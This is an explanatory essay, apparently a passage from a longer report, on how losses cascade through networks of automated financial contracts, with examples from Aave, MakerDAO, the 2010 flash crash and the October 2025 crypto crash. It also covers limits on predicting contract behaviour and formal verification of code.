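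The missing $40 has left $90 of debts unpaid, but the final losses add up to only $40. The owners of the three companies have lost $10 each, and the outside creditors have lost $10. In the basic model, defaults pass a loss along without increasing it. Glasserman and Young (2016), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, describe this as one of the model's main simplifications, because real defaults bring legal costs, delays and forced sales. If each default wasted a tenth of the company's remaining assets, the outside creditors in the example would receive about $25 instead of $40.

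A failure does more damage at some positions in a network than at others. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (2013) found that spillovers are largest when institutions differ in size and when the first one to get into trouble has borrowed heavily, mostly from other financial institutions. Company A is an extreme case because all its debt is to B.

Many smart contracts avoid the problem by taking the money at the start, but this is expensive. Before the loss, the three companies had $80 between them, counting the money due from A's customers, and owed $300, so they couldn't have locked up the full amount of every debt. Contracts that promise to pay later are cheaper, but a default can spread through them.

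Code can make such a default much worse. A transfer on a blockchain normally fails entirely if the account holds less than the full amount. If A owes $100 but has only $20, its program will send nothing unless someone has written a rule for partial payment. B and C then can't pay either. The outside creditors get nothing, while $40 sits unused in the three accounts. The three programs could get stuck even if A's customers had paid in full, because A would need C's money before it could pay B. An accountant would see that the debts mostly cancel out and could settle them all together.

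A program could do this too, if its programmers had planned for it. *Decentralized Payment Clearing using Blockchain and Optimal Bidding* (2021) noted that guidelines from ISDA, the derivatives trade association, didn't specify what should happen when a party to a smart contract defaults. It proposed a blockchain clearing system that would handle defaults automatically. If the system worked well, it could be faster and cheaper than a bankruptcy court.

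Some contracts have no consistent set of payments. Suppose C will default unless B pays it, and B can pay only with money from an insurance contract that pays out if C defaults. If C defaults, B gets the money and pays C, so C doesn't default. But then the insurance pays nothing, B can't pay, and C defaults. *Impact of Contingent Payments on Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2018) cites proofs that this can happen with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a named borrower defaults. A court would have to decide who pays. With code, the outcome would depend on which program ran first, and probably nobody would have chosen that order deliberately.

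Credit default swaps caused trouble in 2008 even without a paradox. The insurer AIG had sold them to several large banks as protection against losses on pools of assets that included risky mortgages. Glasserman and Young explain that in many cases the losses never became large enough for AIG to owe a payout. But as losses grew more likely, the banks demanded more collateral, and AIG ran out of money to provide it. The US government then rescued AIG, and the banks were paid. Machine-executed contracts could trigger the same collateral demands within seconds, before a government could arrange a rescue.

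### One wrong reading, many contracts

On 10 March 2026, a program with a wrong setting caused $26.6 million of forced sales on Aave, although the market had barely moved. Borrowers had put up collateral in a token called wstETH, which represents ether that is earning interest, so its exchange rate against ether rises slowly. Aave caps this rate to prevent anyone from faking a sudden jump. It calculates the cap from an earlier rate, the date of that rate and a maximum speed of growth.

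Chaos Labs ran the program, and its *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains the error. The program tried to enter the rate from seven days before, about 1.228, but the contract allowed an increase of only 3% at a time, so the new figure was 1.192. The contract had no such limit on the date and accepted the one from seven days before. Because the rate was too low for its date, Aave calculated a ceiling below the true exchange rate, and the token's price on Aave dropped by about 2.85%.

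The error was small, but many of the borrowers had little safety margin. They had borrowed ether against a token that normally keeps pace with ether, so a larger margin seemed unnecessary. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) reports 47 forced sales in about two minutes. Every loan had met its collateral requirement just before the error. The borrowers lost about $1.03 million, and people took more than four hours to restore the correct price.

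The program, called a "Risk Agent", made this first update about two hours after Aave's token holders had authorised it. Despite the name, neither company's account describes it as using an AI model. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) argues that simulating the update beforehand would have caught the mistake. LlamaRisk stood to gain from this argument because it also asked for the power to approve future updates, but the check it describes only requires comparing the new ceiling with the current exchange rate.

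The forced sales came to roughly $9 million for each 1% of the false price fall, about the same D as in the second worked example. But no chain reaction followed, because Aave calculated the token's price from its exchange rate and the price of ether, not from trades in the token. Selling the seized tokens therefore couldn't push that price down. A fall in ether wouldn't have mattered much either, since the debts were also in ether. For these loans k was close to zero, which made λ close to zero too.

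An oracle's mistake can also affect several programs at once. On 4 September 2026, the oracle Pragma briefly supplied wrong prices to lending pools on Starknet, another blockchain network. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports that this led to forced sales on 47 loans across several pools. Vesu, the lending service, said its own contracts had worked as intended. That claim is plausible, and it shows why checking each contract separately isn't enough.

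Some attackers create false prices. If a lending program takes its price directly from one blockchain exchange, an attacker can sell heavily there, trigger forced sales at the lower price, and buy back cheaply, all within seconds. Sadeghi and Feinstein calculate that high enough trading fees make this unprofitable. Lenders can also protect themselves by using an average of recent prices, but it falls slowly in a real crash, so they have to demand more collateral.

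Human lenders also get wrong data, but 34 borrowers with 34 different loan officers would probably not all have lost collateral within two minutes. Some officers would have checked another price or been away from their desks.

### Orders along a supply chain

In a supply chain, a cascade can consist of orders and cancellations. Suppose every business in a chain keeps two weeks' stock, and customers normally buy 100 crates of beer a week. One week they buy 110. The retailer orders 110 to replace what it sold, plus 20 to raise its stock to the new target of 220, making 130. The wholesaler receives the order for 130, raises its own target from 200 to 260 and orders 190. By the same rule, the distributor orders 370 from the factory. A 10% rise in sales has led to a 270% rise in orders to the factory.

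If customers buy 110 again the next week, the retailer orders 110, but the wholesaler now has too much stock and orders only 70. The distributor has far more beer than it needs and orders nothing. Each business followed a sensible rule using the only information it had, yet the swings in orders grew along the chain. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

The standard way to study these cascades is the Beer Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. The players can't talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take about two weeks. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to AI agents. With the best combination of model, instructions, shared information and spending limits, the agents' costs were up to 80%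 lower than those of student teams.

The agents were much less reliable than that average suggests. Long and colleagues ran the game 30 times with the same customer demand. With GPT-5 mini and no extra help, the average cost was 3,927 and the worst was 8,644. With Qwen-3 4B, which did better, the retailer's orders hardly differed from one run to the next, but the differences grew at each step towards the factory and as the weeks went by. Small differences build up because a slightly odd order changes the next business's stock, and therefore what that business orders. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip.

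Asking the model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound rule for placing orders, so repetition mostly reproduced their mistakes. A fixed budget worked better because it blocked panic orders, and it cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. GPT-5 mini and Qwen-3 4B are both small models from 2025, so today's best models might well play more steadily.

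In a second experiment, reported in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical AI agents also produced the bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than people's had in earlier studies. Sharing information between the agents reduced the variation further. So AI agents don't necessarily make supply chains less stable than people do, although Long and colleagues' results suggest that some runs can go very badly even when the average is good.

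Neither experiment used machine-executed contracts, which would make a mistaken order harder to take back. A factory manager who receives an order for 370 crates instead of 100 may call the distributor to ask whether it is a typing error. If the order is a contract that automatically takes a deposit and books the trucks, the money has moved before anyone asks. Faster software also doesn't make the beer arrive sooner. An agent that reviews its stock every hour could place hundreds of orders before the first delivery, and it would have to keep track of all the beer already on its way, which human players of the Beer Game tend to forget.

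### Chain reaction or common shock?

The same false price set off all 47 forced sales on Aave by putting each borrower below the limit. The sales came so close together that they looked like a chain reaction, but each would have happened without the other 46. In a true chain reaction, stopping one contract prevents others from executing.

The branching formula can separate the two. Suppose forced sales total $100 million in each of two crashes. In the first, a sale of $10 million starts a chain with λ at 0.9. In the second, bad news directly forces $90 million of sales, and λ is only 0.1. Stopping each chain immediately after the initial sales would prevent $90 million of selling in the first crash but only $10 million in the second. In general, λ is the share of the selling that the chain causes. Garcia Seuma estimated λ at between about 0.1 and 0.2 for one exchange in the record crash of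 October 2025, much closer to the second case.

Slowing the rounds down so that buyers have time to arrive can limit a chain reaction, as can finding someone to take over the collateral without selling it. Neither would have helped the borrowers on Aave much, because they needed somebody to check the price before the program used it. When a common shock is real, such as a sudden fall in the price of ether, even a perfect oracle doesn't help, and the damage depends mainly on how many borrowers have similar limits. AI agents could add to this problem if they all react to news in the same way.

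A shock that hits many firms at once can do enormous damage even if no firm's failure causes another's. In the 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, failed at an estimated cost of $160 billion. Glasserman and Young explain that they all suffered when interest rates rose, and many had lent against property in the same region. They owed one another very little, so cutting the financial links between them would have achieved almost nothing.

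A shared exposure and a chain reaction can also occur together. In August 2007, some investment funds that traded by algorithm had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgages, and sold shares. Other funds held many of the same shares, and their algorithms responded to the falling prices by selling too. The losses spread for several days, although the funds had no contracts with one another. Their similar holdings exposed them all to the first sales, and their own selling then set off more selling.

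## Can anyone predict what a network of linked contracts will do?

Nobody can foresee everything that a large network of contracts will do, but people can often prove that one contract will never do a particular thing. Wolfram argues that some unpredictability comes from computation itself, so no amount of care can remove it. If he is right, even someone who knew every contract and price exactly would sometimes be surprised by what the network did.

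### Wolfram's argument

Wolfram's main example is a tiny program called rule 30. It starts with a row of black and white cells and repeatedly produces a new row from the previous one. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only if it and its right neighbour are both white. Otherwise it becomes white.

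With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows grown from a single black cell are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues with no obvious pattern.

Many calculations have shortcuts. For example, a formula gives the value of $100 after 30 years at 3% interest, about $243, without the need to work through each year. Wolfram believes that rule 30 has no such formula, and that finding the millionth row therefore requires computing the rows before it. He calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that the only way to find out what a system will do is, in effect, to run it or watch it.

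In his 2019 talk, Wolfram based this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that all programs whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. To predict such a program quickly, a person or computer would have to perform more sophisticated computations than the program does, which the principle rules out. The principle is a broad hypothesis rather than a theorem, and "obviously simple" has no exact definition.

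Wolfram treats a network of contracts as one large computation. Each contract responds to others by fixed rules, much as each cell in rule 30 responds to its neighbours. He therefore expects networks of contracts to be irreducible too, and to have consequences that nobody intended.

He applies the same reasoning to what he calls an AI constitution, a set of general rules for how AIs should act, such as "be nice to humans". He thinks any such rule will have cases its writers did not foresee, so they will add a patch, which will have its own unforeseen cases, and so on through "an infinite hierarchy of patches".

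In 2016, Wolfram compared this to a problem in arithmetic. In the late 1800s, Giuseppe Peano wrote down axioms meant to define the whole numbers. According to Wolfram, Kurt Gödel's work in 1931 implied that no finite list of axioms could describe only those numbers, because some bizarre alternative would always fit too. Wolfram expects rules for AIs to permit bizarre behaviour in a similar way, but this is an analogy, since Gödel's work did not cover constitutions.

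### What Rice's theorem rules out

Computer scientists have a proved result that sounds similar. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns questions about what programs do, such as "Does this program ever pay Bob?" Rice proved that if the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no general procedure can answer it correctly for every possible program.

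To see why, suppose a perfect checker existed for the question about Bob. For any program P, we could write a contract that runs P and then pays Bob if P finishes. Checking whether the contract ever pays Bob would then show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The theorem still allows someone to prove that a particular contract never pays Bob. It also allows a checker that works for most contracts and returns "don't know" for the rest, and a cautious lender could refuse to sign those. The theorem doesn't apply to questions with a time limit. Anyone can find out whether a program finishes within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps.

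Wolfram wrote in 2016 that some questions about contracts would be undecidable, meaning that no systematic procedure is sure to answer them. But he suspected that modest amounts of computation would settle most of the questions people naturally ask.

Wolfram's *What Is Ruliology?* also distinguishes irreducibility from undecidability. Anyone can compute the millionth row of rule 30 with enough work, so finding it is a decidable problem even if there is no shortcut. Undecidability arises with questions about an unlimited future, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear.

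The lack of a shortcut may not matter much for cascades, because a computer could work through a chain of 47 forced sales almost instantly. Even if a network of contracts were irreducible, someone with a copy of it and the right inputs could run the copy first to see what would happen.

### What people can guarantee

One way around Rice's theorem is to write contracts in a restricted language. Bitcoin's scripting language has no loops, so every script finishes. A rainfall policy doesn't need loops, since it only has to compare two numbers. Ethereum allows loops, but it charges a fee called gas for each step and stops any transaction that runs out of gas.

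With a cap on steps, someone could in principle check a contract by trying every input, but a single standard-size number on Ethereum has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many to try. The cap also applies to each transaction separately. A contract can store its progress and continue in the next transaction, so it has no fixed limit on what it does over several years.

A proof can cover every case without testing each one. Suppose an escrow contract has only two operations, adding a deposit and making a payout if the account holds enough money. The parties want to be sure that total payouts will never exceed total deposits. Both totals start at zero. A deposit can't break the rule, and the contract blocks any payout that would. So the rule holds after any number of operations, in any order.

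In his July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram calls such opportunities "pockets of computational reducibility" and says that every irreducible system has some. One of his examples is a program that doubles the length of a block of cells. The interior of the pattern it produces looks disorderly, but the boundary on one side can only stay where it is or move inwards, so the disorder can't spread outwards. He also argues that the pattern must eventually settle, and the two arguments together show that the program always gives the right length.

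He nevertheless doubts that proofs can go very far, and asks why people would run a program if they could completely foresee what it would do. The question is reasonable for a calculation, but it doesn't suit a contract. A farmer may know exactly what an insurance contract will do after a reading of 31 millimetres of rain and still want it to run in order to get paid.

Totals can be predictable even when individual outcomes are not. Suppose an insurer sells drought policies to 10,000 farmers, each with an independent 10% chance of a payout. Nobody can say which farmers will receive money, but about 95% of the time the number of payouts will be between 940 and 1,060. This range holds only if the payouts are independent. If all the farms are in one valley, a single dry month could trigger all 10,000 payouts.

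Simulation can find many failures before they cause losses. Algithami recommends that agents simulate a blockchain transaction before signing it, since they can't reverse it afterwards. The result may still differ from the simulation, because other traders can see the pending transaction and get their own executed first.

Simulations also cover only the cases somebody tries. If one input in a million causes a failure, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and even three million tests will miss it about 5% of the time. One of the tiny machines in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* correctly adds 1 to every number from 0 to 62, then turns 63 into 72. An experienced tester might have caught this one, because 63 is 111111 in binary and Wolfram found that numbers of that form were the most likely to cause errors.

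Simulating a whole market is much harder, because the inputs would have to include future prices and how people and agents will react to them. Early-warning signals also have a poor record in real crashes.

### Two correct contracts that fail together

A combination of contracts may fail even if someone has proved that each one works on its own. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2026) gives the example of a bet on a token's price that uses a blockchain exchange as its oracle.

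Suppose the exchange is a program with a pool of 100 ether and $200,000 in stablecoins. Its price for ether is the dollars divided by the ether, or $2,000. It accepts any trade that keeps the product of the two amounts at 20 million, apart from a small fee. Large purchases of ether therefore raise its price steeply.

The second contract is the bet. Two players stake $50,000 each. On a certain date, either can tell the contract to settle, and the first player wins the whole $100,000 if the exchange's price is at least $8,000. With ether at $2,000, the second player expects easy money. But on that date the first player does the following:

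| Step | Ether in the pool | Dollars in the pool | Price of ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Buy 50 ether for $200,000 | 50 | $400,000 | $8,000 |
| Settle the bet and collect $100,000 | 50 | $400,000 | $8,000 |
| Sell the 50 ether back for $200,000 | 100 | $200,000 | $2,000 |

The first player has won the other's $50,000. The two trades cost about $600 with a trading fee of 0.3%. The player doesn't need to own the $200,000, because a flash loan can supply it for the length of the transaction.

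Both contracts did what their programmers intended. The exchange followed its pricing rule, and the bet paid the winner according to the exchange's price. Someone could have proved each correct. But the bet was safe only if neither player could move the price, and inspecting the bet's code alone would not have revealed that they could.

The danger also depends on how much money is in the pool. If the pool were 100 times larger, the trades would cost about $60,000, more than the attacker could win. The same two contracts would then be safe until enough people withdrew their money from the exchange.

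*Clockwork Finance* (Babel, Daian and colleagues, 2021) found that contracts that stay secure when combined are "surprisingly uncommon", especially when one is the other's price oracle. It also showed that an attacker can often make a safe combination unsafe by adding a new contract, at very little cost. So even a complete check of the existing contracts could be out of date once someone adds another.

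Checking every combination of contracts would be an enormous task, since 1,000 contracts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. *Empirical Review of Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (2023) concludes that it will be close to impossible for any designer to ensure that such combinations are safe.

That may be too pessimistic. In *Formal Analysis of Composable DeFi Protocols*, Tolmach, Li and colleagues (2021) built a joint mathematical model of two real blockchain programs, Curve and Compound, to check properties of the pair. Bartoletti and colleagues looked for more general conditions. They call a new contract secure if access to the rest of the blockchain doesn't let an attacker take more from it than they could by interacting only with that contract.

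They proved that a contract passes this test if an attacker's actions elsewhere cannot change the data it reads and some conditions on how tokens move are met. The bet fails this test because the attacker can change the price. If a contract also works the same way for every caller, its designer can usually examine only the contracts it depends on, which rules out most of the 166 million groups.

These results are a limited guide to cascades because the model doesn't allow two contracts to call each other. It also measures what an attacker can take, but a wave of forced sales can happen without an attacker. Two lending programs that share no code can still trigger forced sales in each other if they hold the same kind of collateral.

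### What machine-checked proofs can do

Formal verification means writing a precise specification of what a program should do, then a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that the program meets it. Doing this for real software used to be too expensive for most projects. It has historically taken years of expert work, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

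In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had produced such proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a statement that no permitted input would cause a crash, then proved the statement for the compiled machine code. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the new version correct. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary tests could easily have missed it for years.

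An AI model's tendency to make things up does little harm when it writes proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also a small program, so people can examine it carefully.

The guarantees for the "123 verified libraries" cover only 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). RBC-Ukraine adds that each program could do only one thing at a time. A cascade involves many programs that affect one another, and proving anything about them is much harder.

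These methods suit individual contracts, which are often short and hard to fix after launch. Blockchain developers already use the methods. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes proofs about the Monad blockchain's rules for the minimum balance an account must keep. The team found a design flaw while modeling the rules mathematically, before anyone had written the code, and later proved that the code matched the model.

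A proof can also fail to cover the software that a verified program runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes ran random tests on a verified compression program and found a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which sells verified code. The two companies disagree sharply about what the bugs mean, and Cryspen has published a reply on the strengths and limits of verification.

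### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and somebody has to choose the specification. For example, the contract behind the March 2026 error on Aave had rules that limited increases in the exchange rate but not changes to the date. A proof that the contract followed those rules would have succeeded, and the 47 forced sales would still have happened.

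A lending program's specification might require it to offer a borrower's collateral for sale whenever the health factor falls below 1. A proof that the program meets its specification would then guarantee the sales that make up a cascade. The rule may be right for each lender but still bad for the market.

Finding the right rule is often harder than checking whether code follows it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known logic bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. The model Claude Mythos 5 wrote informal proofs that the code was correct and looked for where the proofs failed. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers told it the rule, but only 8 when it had to work out the rule from the code.

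Newer models are better at guessing the rule. With a different method, in which the model reviewed the code, Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs without help and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The later models had memorized some of the older bugs from their training, which may explain part of their success. With contracts, the rule may not be in the code at all. For example, a program that pays out when rainfall is below 40 millimetres doesn't show what the parties would have wanted if the weather station had burned down.

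A useful specification for a whole network might be that forced sales stay below $100 million if the price of ether falls by 10%. Proving this from the code would also require assumptions about how many buyers would turn up.

The same difficulty is worse for the AI constitution. A short list of rules can guarantee something precise, such as a limit on payouts, but people don't agree on what "be nice to humans" requires. Wolfram said in an interview quoted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* that there is no mathematical definition of what people want AIs to be like. Even if a computer could instantly calculate every consequence of a constitution, people would still disagree about which to accept, and they would change their minds.

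So Wolfram is probably right that such rules would need endless patching, as human laws do. He wanted AI constitutions to allow for amendments, and he expected different countries to want different constitutions. But some smart contracts are designed so that nobody can change their rules.

### How much of the claim survives

Wolfram's conclusion is better supported than his explanation. No finite set of tests or rules can guarantee that an open network of contracts will never do anything unwanted, because anyone can add a contract and nobody can list every unwanted outcome in advance. This is true even if every contract is as simple as a rainfall insurance policy.

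Cascades can be hard to forecast even if they aren't computationally irreducible. The branching formula is a shortcut of the kind that rule 30 seems to lack, yet it forecasts badly when λ is close to 1 and known only roughly. Improving the forecast would take better data on borrowers and buyers rather than a faster computer.

Wolfram hasn't shown that real networks of financial contracts behave like rule 30. The failures on Aave and in the bet example were surprising when they happened, but they have short explanations. Contract networks may behave more like rule 30 as they grow, especially if the contracts depend on neural networks that nobody can interpret.

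Even then, his own example of the doubling program suggests that designers can choose the few outcomes that would cause the most damage and prove that the code rules them out. For example, a contract whose code caps sales of collateral at $1 million an hour will stay within that limit whatever the rest of the network does.

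## How have real cascades among automated contracts unfolded?

Automatic rules worsened the effects of an unusually large sale or a sudden fall in prices in three well-documented cascades: the US stock market's flash crash of 2010, the failed auctions of the lending program MakerDAO in 2020, and the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025. All three involved fixed programs and human traders, and nobody has established that AI agents played a part. The 2025 crash is the most informative because one exchange's public records make it possible to estimate how much of the selling was a chain reaction.

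### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. These figures come from a joint report by the SEC, which regulates US stock markets, and the CFTC, which regulates futures. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and that $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared.

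The official report traced the crash to one large order. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program designed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

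This rule made the program sell faster whenever other people traded more. Figures in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, imply that trading averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute over the three previous days. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. Instead it sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes, roughly five times as fast.

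Some of the extra volume came from traders who bought contracts and quickly resold them. In an early draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) called this "hot potato" trading and thought it had made the fall worse. If one contract changes hands ten times, a program that follows volume counts ten trades and sells more, even though no new buyer has arrived.

The published version examined 16 high-frequency traders, whose programs trade all day but hold little for long. They did not change their behaviour when prices fell. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Shortly before the low point, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. By 2:45 p.m., the remaining offers to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning, so k in the branching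 formula had become very large.

The fall also spread to individual shares, partly because some traders bought E-minis and sold shares to balance the risk. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price drops to a chosen level. Those orders went off when hardly anyone was buying. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at the start of that period.

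An automatic five-second pause in E-mini trading halted the fall, and by 3:08 p.m. the contract was almost back to its earlier price. Stop-loss orders are among the simplest machine-executed instructions, and each one worked as designed. But their owners, who had presumably wanted protection from a lasting fall, sold at the bottom of one that lasted minutes.

Some people dispute the central role of the mutual fund's program. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the market-data company Nanex argued that the program never placed orders for immediate sale, while a later study found that about half its orders were for immediate sale.

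### MakerDAO's auctions in March 2020

MakerDAO lends a stablecoin called Dai to people who deposit ether or other tokens as collateral. In 2020, a borrower had to keep at least $150 of ether for every $100 of Dai. If the collateral's value fell below that level, MakerDAO's program auctioned it in lots of 50 ether, and specialised bidders called keepers used bots to compete for them.

On 12 March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic shook markets, ether fell by 43% in a day, from $194 to $111. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* describes how people rushed to trade, repay loans and add collateral. Ethereum can process only a limited number of transactions at a time, so users outbid one another to get theirs through, and the average fee rose more than sixfold. The oracle's price updates had to wait in the same queue. At one point the program used a price of $166 for ether when the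 market price was about $130.

This delay gave some borrowers time to save their loans. But when the update arrived, the program's price fell by more than 20% in one step. A borrower who had seemed to have $190 of collateral for every $100 of debt now had about $149, just below the limit. Some borrowers used services that automatically repaid debt or added collateral as a loan neared the limit. Those services failed because the price jumped past the level at which they would have acted.

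MakerDAO then had to run 4,447 auctions for about 1,200 loans, with only about four keepers to bid. According to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), one keeper had technical problems and another ran out of Dai. The other two began bidding almost nothing and often won because no competing bid got through. ForkLog cites a count of 1,462 auctions won this way, about a third of the total, and Glassnode estimates that the winners took more than $8 million of ether for practically nothing.

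Borrowers needed Dai to repay their loans and keepers needed it to bid, and the shortage pushed its price as high as $1.13. Every debt became more expensive to repay just as the collateral behind it was losing value.

The near-zero bids did not push other borrowers below the limit, because the program took ether's price from the wider market rather than from its own auctions. The damage spread mainly through the transaction queue. Falling prices led to more transactions, which delayed the price updates, repayments and bids that should have limited the losses.

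The affected borrowers kept the Dai they had borrowed but lost all their collateral. One of them should have got about 74 ether back and received none. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that borrowers received up to $2.5 million less than they might have if the auctions had worked. The program was also left about 5.4 million Dai short. It covered this by creating and selling 20,980 of its own tokens, so the token holders paid for the shortfall, but it did not compensate the borrowers.

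MakerDAO found too little evidence to say whether the near-zero bids were an attack. In *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) blame bots that failed to cope with the congestion, which let others win at negligible cost by bidding manually. Glassnode thought the first winner was probably a bot. The auction program followed its rule and sold to the highest bidder, regardless of who placed the bids.

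### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

In October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports, which triggered a drop in cryptocurrency prices. According to Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in roughly 1.6 million accounts within a few hours, the largest such episode on record. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that Bitcoin fell to 18% below its record high.

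Most of the positions were perpetual futures, which are bets on a price that have no end date. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price. A 10% fall would use up the $1,000, so the exchange closes the position after a fall of about 9%. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can act, the loss is $1,200 and somebody else has to cover the remaining $200.

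Most exchanges keep the details of forced sales private, but Hyperliquid, which runs on a blockchain, publishes every position and forced trade. In August 2026, Garcia Seuma used these records to estimate k and D in successive periods of the crash. The table gives k as the price fall per $100 million of forced sales and D as the forced sales per 1% price fall.

| Period (UTC) | Forced sales on the open market | k, per $100 million | D, per 1% fall | λ |
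|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | $80 million | 1.0% | $3.1 million | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 18:00–20:50 | $55 million | 1.0% | $9.8 million | 0.10 |
| 20:50–21:20 | $644 million | 0.3% | $58.7 million | 0.20 |
| 21:20–22:10 | $71 million | 2.1% | $6.8 million | 0.14 |
| 22:10–24:00 | $1 million | 23.8% | $0.1 million | 0.03 |

Even in the worst half hour, each dollar of forced selling set off only about 20 cents more. A chain like that dies out quickly and adds a quarter to the initial sales. Garcia Seuma got a similar answer with a second method, which treated the $644 million of the first half hour as the initial shock. By the following midday the total was $733 million, or 1.14 times the initial amount, which implies that λ was about 0.12.

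Garcia Seuma concludes that the largest crash of its kind was more a large shock hitting existing positions than a runaway chain reaction. Before the tariff announcement, traders had borrowed heavily, and the exchange would close each position if the price fell to a set limit. The news drove prices down through one cluster of these limits after another. About 88% of the forced selling came within 30 minutes, and D was six times as high in that half hour as just before. On this reading, most of the positions would have closed even if the forced sales had not moved the price.

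The exchange's backstop also kept λ low. It absorbed just under 63% of the forced sales, by value, before they reached the open market. In the worst minute, 21:19, it absorbed $576 million of the $641 million in positions that Hyperliquid forced to be sold. The $733 million total excludes the backstop's share; with it, forced sales came to about $1.96 billion. If all $1.96 billion had reached the open market, D would have been about 2.7 times as high. Even with k unchanged, λ would have been about 0.5 in the first half hour, enough to double the initial sales.

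Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a backstop would have a higher λ. The study contrasts Hyperliquid with Binance, which reimbursed $283 million after the crash, but that sum doesn't measure λ and the two exchanges differed in other ways.

Hyperliquid also made profitable traders share the losses. When neither the market nor an exchange's reserves can cover the losing positions, the exchange closes winning positions on the other side, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. Chitra, who works for the risk-modelling company Gauntlet, reports that Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes, and *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) divides the episode into 16 rounds. Chitra estimates that profitable traders lost $45 million to $51.7 million more than needed to cover the shortfall. Some of them may have held those positions to offset losses elsewhere,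 and would have lost that protection during the crash.

### How reliable is the low estimate?

The second method counts everything in the first 30 minutes as the initial shock, so it can't detect a chain reaction that starts and finishes within that time. Such fast chains are possible because a forced sale can lower the price and trigger another within seconds. The 0.12 is only the share of forced selling that came after the first 30 minutes.

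The first method avoids this problem, but its result depends on a surprisingly low value of k. In the half hour with the most selling, each dollar of forced sales seems to have moved the price only a third as much as it had just before. But other data from the same exchange suggest that trading became harder. For six major cryptocurrencies, the quoted cost of making a large trade rose to between 3.2 and 9.1 times its usual level during the crash. The low k could still be right, because very large sales often move the price less per dollar than small ones. If k had stayed at its level from just before the crash, however, λ would have been nearly 0.6.

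Garcia Seuma also used a third method, based on how closely forced sales followed one another in time. Its estimate is about 0.57 in calm markets, because forced sales tend to cluster for reasons other than chain reactions, so only changes in the estimate are very informative. A growing chain reaction should have raised the estimate, but it fell to 0.28 in the first half hour of the crash. This supports the main conclusion, though all three methods use the same records of the same crash.

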